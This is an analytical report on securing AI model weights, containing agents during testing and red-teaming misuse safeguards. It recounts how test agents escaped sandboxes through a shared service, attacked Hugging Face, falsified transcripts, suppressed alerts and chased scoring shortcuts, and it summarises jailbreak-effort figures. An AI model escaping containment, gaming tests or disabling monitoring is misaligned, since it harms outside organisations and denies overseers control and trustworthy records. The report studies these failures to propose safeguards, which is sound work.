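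Encrypted model weights still need protection from theft, because a thief could store them in case the encryption can later be broken. According to Daily Sabah, the US National Security Agency warned in December that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threaten encryption, though not immediately.

The Code also calls for hardened interfaces, meaning tighter limits on the programs through which people and software reach the weights. One method is to restrict how fast data can leave. Heron has 300 billion parameters, and at two bytes each its weights take up 600 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an intruder could copy them in eight minutes. But a server that only answers users, producing 2,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, can work within a limit of 8 kilobytes a second. At that speed the theft would take 2.4 years. An intruder who controlled 100 such servers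 could take a different part from each and finish in nine days, so the company also needs to monitor the total data leaving all its servers.

Rate limits don't stop an employee whose job includes moving weights. For insiders, the Code prescribes background checks on anyone who might gain access to the weights, training in how to spot and report suspicious behaviour, and limiting direct access to as few people as possible. The company must review who has access at least every six months. The Code also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, and prescribes sandboxing to contain it.

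Commitment 6's controls apply during development, but signatories don't have to give the AI Office their full report, explaining their security goal and how the controls meet it, until the model goes on sale. Before then, the regulator may have little evidence that early copies of the model have been protected.

### Testing the controls and recording what they miss

Signatories to the Code commit to frequently red-teaming their networks and buildings, rewarding outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, and periodically testing staff integrity. A security team must watch for alerts and respond to them. The Code calls for independent outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer judges whether it is. This is a weak point, because a team that doesn't know what it has missed will tend to rate itself adequate.

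A test should start with the access the chosen attacker would have. For SL3, Heron's company would give its testers an ordinary staff account, then a contractor's account, and see how far they get. If they reach the weights, the company has found a gap. If they fail, that is some evidence that the company could keep out a small criminal group, but almost none that it could keep out a state. Four testers working for two weeks put in eight person-weeks, whereas the SL4 attacker in RAND's table has about 5,000.

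The remaining risks go into a record that names an owner and a review date for each. One entry might read: "We do not expect to stop a foreign intelligence service. We have not tested the evaluator's network. Two engineers can still export weights without a second person's approval; we will remove this by 1 May." Without such a record, managers may take "secure" to mean secure against everybody. A leak would embarrass the company and could help an intruder, so the company should guard the record as closely as its passwords.

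### What the technical standards add

The EU Code concentrates on the weights, while ETSI's standard covers more of the development system and lifecycle. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Stage | Developers or operators "shall" | They "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess AI security risks when deciding whether to build; vet outside suppliers | Encourage staff to report risks |
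| Data collection | Document where public data came from and how they obtained and used it | Record each item's web address and the time of collection |
| Training | Keep development in separate environments with minimal access; protect confidential weights proportionately | Log changes to the model's configuration |
| Testing | Test everything they release for security | Use independent testers |
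| Release and use | Publish digital fingerprints of shared model files; log what users and the system do | Analyse the logs |
| Updating | Supply security patches where possible | Test a major update as a new model |
| Withdrawal | Securely delete the relevant data and settings | (no recommendation) |

The standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that someone read them. It also requires developers to document their data sources but only recommends recording the web address and time, which would let them check whether a known batch of poisoned pages had entered their training data. Anyone who writes the standard into a contract should make both recommendations mandatory.

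ETSI also requires secure supply-chain processes. Before Heron's company uses an outside code library, it has to assess the risks, and if the library is poorly documented, it needs extra controls. The fingerprints in the table also protect the company's own customers, by letting them check whether a download is genuine. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

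The word "shall" in ETSI EN 304 223 binds only those who claim to meet the standard or have agreed to follow it. ETSI adopted the current version, V2.1.1, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but national adoption doesn't make it law. The Estonian edition lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard, so following it probably doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the AI Act.

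The standard is partly based on the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The code, published in January 2025, also distinguishes "shall" from "should", but all of it is voluntary.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), published in final form by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 26 July 2024, adds AI practices to version 1.1 of NIST's general framework for secure software. NIST recommends that teams trace where training data came from, check it for tampering before use, and protect model weights against unauthorised access and changes. The document is intended for companies that build models, build products on them, or buy those products. It is guidance only. In January 2025, President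 Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST produced it, but buyers can still require suppliers to follow it by contract.

### A developer that waits until release

Suppose the law required Heron's company to protect the weights only once the model was released, on 1 July. Pre-training runs for 13 weeks from January, and the company saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, each week. The cloud host backs up each checkpoint, which makes 26 copies. Two researchers also each copy a late checkpoint to their own machines. Researchers at some laboratories still do this, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In May the company sends a copy to an outside evaluator. By the time the duty begins, 29 copies exist besides the finished model.

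| Copies | Exposed to | Under a stage-by-stage duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 checkpoints and 13 backups at the cloud host | Stolen staff accounts; the host's own technicians | Encryption and a register before the first save; early deletion of checkpoints nobody needs |
| 2 on researchers' machines | Theft, malware, a careless upload | No local copies; researchers work on the company's servers |
| 1 at the evaluator | Whoever can break into the evaluator | Access through the company's systems, or proof of equal security |
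| The finished model, from July | Attackers on every route | The same controls, already tested |

A thief might prefer a checkpoint saved before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, because it has no refusals to remove. Such a checkpoint follows instructions worse than the finished model, but fixing that costs far less than pre-training.

The cloud host is easy to overlook as a security risk because almost none of its staff have permission to read the weights, but many more may have physical access to the machines that process them. Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights from people with that access. The company would have to arrange it before training, since the host may need different chips.

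Under a stage-by-stage duty, the company would have to set its security goal before buying computing time, have the register and encryption working before the first checkpoint, and test both before sending weights to anyone else. California's SB 53 leaves developers to write their own plans for unreleased weights, whereas a stronger rule would set deadlines and require evidence at each one. The rule needn't require full protection on the first day, when Heron can barely form a sentence. The company could tighten controls at fixed points in training, provided it sets those points in advance rather than waiting until the model shows unexpected capabilities.

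### What tighter security costs

Researchers bear much of the burden, because they have to request access, wait for approvals and work on locked-down machines. If the new controls take half an hour a day from each of 200 researchers, Heron's company loses 100 hours daily, equivalent to about 12 full-time staff. Newsit reports that stricter access, higher spending and limits on handling research data could slow the development of new models while companies are racing each other. The delay would hurt each company less if all of them had to follow the same rule.

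Tight security can also make it harder to work with outside evaluators. They do better work when they can examine a model's internals and try a version without safeguards, and the EU Code directs developers to provide such access where appropriate. But every extra person with deep access is another possible route to the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI has given outsiders access through an online interface so that the weights stay under its control. This is safer, but an interface may not reveal enough for the most thorough tests. Letting evaluators work inside the developer's own secured systems seems a better compromise, although it makes them more dependent on the company they are judging.

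Developers who publish their weights need to keep them secret only until publication. Commitment 6 of the EU Code stops applying to a model once anyone can download it. Theft before then would take away the developer's chance to test the model and decide against publishing. After publication, the developer still has to protect its code, its credentials and the integrity of the files, because an attacker who replaces them with a doctored version could reach everyone who downloads it.

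Publishing a model's weights also gives up control over its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that open models help defenders find and fix flaws. Hugging Face, for example, recently used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models misclassified its work as an attack and refused to help. Open models have this benefit, but publication can't be reversed, so a developer needs to finish testing for misuse before it publishes.

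Open releases also affect closed developers, because the EU Code exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of any model whose weights are public. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model, but a model can be weaker overall and still stronger at some tasks. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software from scratch. Heron might be worse than Kimi K3 at most things but better at finding flaws in power-station software. A safer rule would exempt Heron only if a public model at least matched it at every dangerous task the developer has to assess.

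## Keeping models contained during training and testing

Most controls on model weights are meant to keep intruders out. A model that can run code is already inside the developer's systems, so the developer also has to stop it from escaping them. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when models under test broke into Hugging Face. This is probably the best-documented containment failure so far, because both companies and a group of outside investigators have published accounts of it.

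### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must find a weakness in some software and show that an attacker could use it. An agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can work through many steps by itself, attempted each task in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in early July.

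According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), an internal research model did most of the damage. The company had trained this model to be persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that can review their riskier actions. Removing the filters made sense for this measurement, but it is less clear that the test required removing the other two safeguards. Without them, the sandboxes were the main protection, and they all relied on one shared service for software packages. The agents used that service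 to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The test itself added to the pressure on agents to find illegitimate ways to finish. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents that had no legitimate way to finish kept trying other ways. Checking that every task has a solution therefore helps contain models as well as improving the test.

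### Warnings before the attack

The trouble began during ordinary training on 8 May, when an agent with a spreadsheet to complete tried and failed to reach the internet for some missing files. Four days later, another agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a file. By 26 May, agents were getting online through the service, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

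On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use caused the service to fail. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes they had found and told its maker about the flaw.

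OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet by another route. Testing the rebuilt service with a fresh attack before the restart might have exposed that route. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the message board meant, although their own staff had seen it.

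Training had also made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks in unintended ways, and that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had trained that model while the message board and the internet route were open. A developer that finds an escape during training has to examine the model as well as repair the sandbox, because the model may have learned from the escape.

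### How the attack came to light

Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, using login credentials that others had left exposed online and flaws in the platform's software. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the system. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

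Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who compared the companies' accounts. Three days later it disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitor at OpenAI flagged agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they called Hugging Face on 20 July, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack, which had begun nine days earlier.

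OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models, but on 29 July it found one more copy in use. A developer can't be sure it has stopped a model without a complete list of where that model is running.

### Where the accounts differ

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | Internet access on 8 July; attack on 11 July | First recovered action on 9 July; entry into production on 11 July | Main message board on 8 July; attack on 11 July |
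| What they counted | 41 servers on which agents ran code | 17,613 actions | About 700 agents in the attack |
| What the agents were after | Solutions to the tasks | Answers in its datasets | Mainly clues about how the scoring worked |

The dates are consistent when each is matched to the event it marks. California's figure of two and a half days covers only the attack.

The accounts differ more substantially on motive. Hugging Face's post-mortem, as Fortune (2026) reported it, describes agents searching for answers that would let them pass the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They held back because they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This makes the investigators' explanation more convincing, at least for the agents that led the effort. As a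 remedy, locking away the answers would have done little to discourage agents that already had them.

The accounts also seem to conflict over whether tampering succeeded. OpenAI found that no attempt to falsify an agent's recorded actions had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues judged that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Both could be right if the transcripts and the monitoring logs are separate records, but an investigator needs to know which record they are reading before relying on it.

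California alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. But according to OpenAI's timeline, its own alert on 19 July played a role in the discovery, though that alert concerned a different group of agents.

The outside investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded or what it planned to fix, so their work can't explain why the run continued after 27 June. METR has since called for fuller investigations of the active safeguards, the role of training and whether the proposed fixes address the causes. Such investigations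 could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its work and barred high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems. It put two separate layers of network controls around these runs and began hardening or replacing the services they share. It also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing.

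Under a new rule that reverses the decision of 27 June, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. In late August, it was still developing tools to halt a whole class of tests at once and to end a run automatically when nobody answers an alert.

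OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so detecting the same attack is an easy test. In early experiments, OpenAI's commercial instructions and software made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might still have been enough for the break-in, since a single agent started the main message board.

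### Escapes at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests were misconfigured, and one model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. The setup was the first protection to fail. Even a well-designed sandbox won't contain a model if the settings for a particular run give it access to outside systems, so someone has to compare those settings with the plan before each run.

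Models from Meta and Google also overstepped their limits in tests run by the security company Irregular. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Meta acknowledged its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has also had incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face attack. When an outside company runs a test, the developer may know the model best while the tester controls the machines. The two need to agree beforehand who watches the run and who can end it, or each may leave these jobs to the other.

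A developer should record a model's attempts to breach a sandbox even when they fail, because a similar attempt might succeed in a different setup. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), for example, mentions a report by the AI company Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file from a sandboxed test to a server in Beijing.

### Detection without a stop

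On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours. If so, OpenAI was much too slow by its new standard, under which it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and gives them another 30 to rule out a false alarm.

When a monitor raises an alarm that a model has crossed a boundary, the run ends only if someone sees the alarm, believes it, has the authority to act and has a control that reaches every affected machine. Any of these can fail even if the monitor works perfectly. A developer that tests only its monitor could detect every planted escape and still stop none of them, so being unable to stop a run is a separate containment gap from being unable to detect an escape.

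Agents can do a lot in the meantime. The 17,613 actions Hugging Face recorded took place in less than five days, an average of at least about 150 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 300 more actions in the two hours after the alarm.

An automatic stop would remove most of the delay, but it would also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the company building Heron tests it with 2,000 agents and the monitor raises one false alarm for every 1,000 agents each day. Stopping the whole run at every alarm would interrupt it twice a day, and engineers would soon look for a way to turn the stop off. A better response would be to freeze the suspect agent and cut its connections immediately, but save its work so that it can resume if the alarm is false. The whole run should stop automatically if an agent reaches an outside system, or if agents that should be isolated start exchanging messages.

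The mechanism for stopping a run must also work when monitoring fails. In October, OpenAI announced its discovery that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A run should therefore halt if it stops receiving a regular signal that its monitor is working.

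### What to require before a risky run

A legal duty could require six steps before a risky run begins.

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Lists the systems the model may reach, the safeguards that are off and why, and the maximum number of agents and hours | A dated approval; an automatic comparison with the actual settings at launch |
| Tested isolation | Has people and its strongest available model attack the sandbox and every service it shares | Records of the attacks; a map of all connections; a fresh test after any repair |
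| Live monitoring | Watches network traffic, actions and contact between agents | The time each planted escape took to raise an alarm; logs that agents cannot alter |
| A named person able to stop the run | Puts that person and a deputy on duty, free to act without asking permission | A signed authority; a record of that person halting a live run |
| Rehearsal | Stages an escape without warning the responders | The time until the last process stopped; a search for copies still running |
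| Search for earlier events | Looks for similar behaviour in its own logs, incident records and reports from suppliers | The searches and results; a second team's check of a sample; a written decision on every unresolved event |

The search should come first because its results can change the other steps. By 7 July, OpenAI had records of the May internet access, the June alert and the compromise found on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Someone who had to explain all three in one document before the restart would have found it hard to treat each as a minor fault.

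The definition of "risky" should depend on what the model can do and what it can access. A rule limited to hacking tests would not have covered the first events, which happened while agents were completing spreadsheets and looking for a protein database. A reasonable rule would cover any run in which a model with strong hacking ability can execute code, and would set stricter requirements when the developer turns safeguards off.

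Testing the isolation is hard because a small trial can miss rare escapes that become likely in a large run. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A trial with 300 agents would have no escapes about 97% of the time. In a run of 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 95%, and one may be enough for others to follow if it can tell them how.

The company will get stronger evidence from the design of the sandbox than from a bigger trial. To be 95% confident that a run of 30,000 agents has less than a 5% chance of an escape, it would need about 1.8 million trials without an escape, even if the trials were independent. An inspector can check directly whether any connection leads out of the sandbox, including through a shared service. The attacks then test whether the map of connections is right.

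The person with authority to stop the run shouldn't have to prove that it is dangerous. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood much of what was happening and still let the run continue. By default, an unexplained boundary crossing should end the run, and continuing should require a written reason from someone outside the team whose results depend on it. Some rehearsals should take place at inconvenient times, since the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday.

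These steps would take staff away from research and delay some runs. They also wouldn't stop every escape, because a capable model may find a flaw that no tester knew about, which is a good reason to demand evidence for the later steps even when the isolation tests find no flaws.

### How many times OpenAI lost control

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common these failures are, and California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, has put the number in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The number of incidents reported publicly is 27. NPR reports that the state claims the figure of over 80 exceeds both what OpenAI has disclosed and what outside researchers have found.

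The larger figure is the number of times that, according to the state, OpenAI itself reported losing control. It doesn't count agents, and it may include escapes that never reached anyone else's systems. The attorney general's office made a stronger claim in its announcement, calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

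If both figures use the same definition, subtracting 27 from 80 therefore suggests at least 53 events that the public hasn't heard about, though not necessarily attacks. The totals depend heavily on what counts as one incident. The state's announcement counts the attack on Hugging Face as one, although it involved about 700 agents from several test runs. Without the total number of runs, the figures also can't show how often OpenAI's tests go wrong or whether they are getting safer.

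OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. Other developers have also had escapes, which supports his first point but does not show whether OpenAI has had 27 escapes or more than 80.

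OpenAI could settle most of this with a list giving, for each event, the date, the run, the systems the agents reached, when OpenAI detected the problem and when it stopped the run. The state complains that OpenAI has supplied little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which describe selected incidents only in general terms.

### Which laws applied during the tests

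The research model behind most of the July attack was never meant for customers, so it shows clearly which laws depend on release.

| Law | Did it reach the July tests? |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes. Large developers must assess the risks of internal use and follow their own safety plans |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, if the version under test counts as the model on sale; perhaps not for the research model |
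| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No. Its duties concern products on the market, and none had started by July |
| New York RAISE Act | No. It starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance | The state argues that they did; no court has ruled |

The gap in European law has an odd result. Both models attacked the same company from the same testing system, but the one that did more harm may fall outside the Act because OpenAI didn't plan to sell it. The Commission also had no power to enforce Article 55 until August.

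SB 53 avoids that problem, but if a developer's plan doesn't give a named person the power to stop a run, the law doesn't either.

General law has the widest reach. Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't need to show that a model was on sale or above a computing threshold. Announcing the lawsuit, he described the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." But an engineer on 7 July couldn't learn from a general prohibition what to check before restarting a test, and a court will decide which safeguards were proper only long after the damage. Criminal law fits even less well, because hacking offences usually require intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

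## Finding ways to misuse a model before release

A model that never leaves its sandbox can still help a customer hurt someone. To find out how, testers have to act like such a customer and see what help they can get. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then judge whether all this is enough. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) adds tests of the model's capabilities and sets conditions for the people who run them.

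### Choosing the harmful uses to prevent

AISI suggests starting from the developer's usage policy and turning each ban into a requirement. If the policy bans using Heron for cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent this. Each requirement should also name the attackers the company has in mind and state any assumptions about them. One might read, "Someone with a paid account, ordinary programming skills and a month to spare must not get working attack code for hospital systems." That is specific enough for testers to try to disprove, unlike "Heron is safe."

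The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider. Three involve misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, and the manipulation of whole populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control over the model. UK AISI concentrates its misuse testing on hacking and on chemical and biological capabilities, where the harm could be especially large.

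The choice of which kinds of misuse to test matters because protection against one may not extend to another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's experts needed about five hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that tested only for biological misuse could truthfully publish the five-hour figure without mentioning other kinds of misuse.

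### Testing the model without its safeguards

Testers next measure how much Heron could help an attacker without its safeguards. They use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, and switch off the filters. Otherwise a low score could mean either that Heron can't do the task or that it refused. If this version helps an attacker no more than a search engine would, the safeguards have little to prevent and the company can focus its effort elsewhere. The test needs strict containment, as OpenAI's experience in July showed.

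Testers can underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. The Code requires them to match the skill of the attackers in the chosen scenario and the tools that customers will have. UK AISI once spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around a single model, which raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate, which would make attacks cheaper.

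Scores can also be too high. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models took shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut earns a point without showing that it could carry out the attack. Someone therefore has to read the record of what the model did, as well as count its successes.

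The most useful comparison is with what people can do without the model. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with access to leading AI models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differed by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the rate with AI would be 54%. That would still be a large increase, though someone with a feasible protocol would still have to carry out the experiment successfully.

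For a developer that publishes its model's weights, testing the helpful-only version matters more than any test of safeguards, because users can bypass the safeguards. Such a developer should assume that attackers will have roughly the same capabilities as the helpful-only version.

### Attacking the safeguards

AISI sorts safeguards into those that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep dangerous people from getting access, and those that keep the first two working over time. Testers should attack each safeguard separately and then the finished product. If they attack only the finished product, a strong filter may hide that Heron's trained refusals have stopped working until the filter itself fails.

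The testers' main target is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many harmful requests. It is more dangerous than a single harmful answer obtained by luck because an attacker can use it at every step of a long project. The testers also have to check the model's answers. AISI warns that a model's compliance doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

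Evaluation teams therefore need people who understand the harm as well as people who understand models. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published and respected test, or three years' work in the field. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. A developer whose search fails may continue, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

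Outside testers sometimes find faults that a patch can't fix. CyberScoop reported that government red-teamers working with Anthropic found a jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its whole safeguard system. A week before launch is too late for that, so serious red-teaming should start while developers can still change the design.

### How long safeguards have held out

In a report covering models released up to October 2025, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have. For some models, finding a jailbreak now takes longer. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method. The second system took over seven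 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. The seven-hour figure also applies only to the first person to find the method. If the method became public, the next attacker might need ten minutes, as with the first system. A measurement of effort can therefore go out of date as soon as a method is published, which is a good reason to follow AISI's advice to retest regularly.

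Developers can't count on more capable models being harder to misuse, either. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

External testing can find a serious gap in a model's safeguards without establishing that the developer has closed it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The model was strong at hacking, completing 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's red-teamers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied,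 including long tasks that involved using tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measured effort in money instead of hours. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated how much an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as hacking.

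| Model | Attackers | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of AISI's two systems | Experts; biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of AISI's two systems | Experts; biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Experts; hacking | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's toolkit; several areas | $58 for all areas, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI's toolkit; several areas | Under $300 |
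| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI's toolkit; several areas | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reportedly fixed those specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI's headline figures are based on an attacker who makes little effort, while AISI's experts learn from each failure and change their approach.

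Franco's finding that Fable 5 gave harmful answers in 2.72% of attempts is also compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for it, because scattered successes needn't come from one reusable method. A developer should report both how often individual attempts succeed and how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, since the second indicates how hard it is for an attacker to succeed reliably.

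Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, apparently responding to FAR.AI's results, told WIRED that they were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. His point is fair, since a count of answered requests doesn't show how much each answer would help an attacker. But differences in severity don't explain why the same attacks failed against two of Gemini's rivals.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

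As in the retest of Heron's persuasive-story flaw, 300 attempts that all fail give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. For n failed attempts, this upper bound, p, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, so 3,000 failures would bring it down to 0.1%.

Even if a bound of 1% is correct, it is weak protection against a patient attacker. If the true rate were 1%, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

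The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are, because testers tend to try each idea in many wordings. If the 300 attempts were 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

Real attackers make the problem worse because they use each refusal to choose their next attempt, so their 300th attempt may be much better than their first. Once something works, they repeat it, and their success rate jumps from nearly zero to nearly one. FAR.AI found that for some models, attackers who could learn in this way would have about ten times as many universal jailbreaks available. In the GPT-5.5 exercise, a test that ended after five hours would presumably have found no universal jailbreak, however many failed attempts it had recorded.

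For adaptive attackers, counting teams makes more sense than counting attempts. Suppose five separate teams each spend 40 hours on Heron and all fail. The same formula, with n = 5, gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that another team of similar skill would succeed in 40 hours. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 29 teams. No developer is likely to hire that many, so the case for Heron's safeguards also needs an explanation of why the attacks failed. For example, a filter may have blocked them for a reason that would apply to other attacks too.

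### Estimating the flaws nobody found

When testers find flaws, the company can estimate how many they missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws in Heron's safeguards and team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Team B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of whatever is there. If so, its 15 flaws are about half the total:

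total ≈ (20 × 15)/10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 of the estimated 30 remain to be found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

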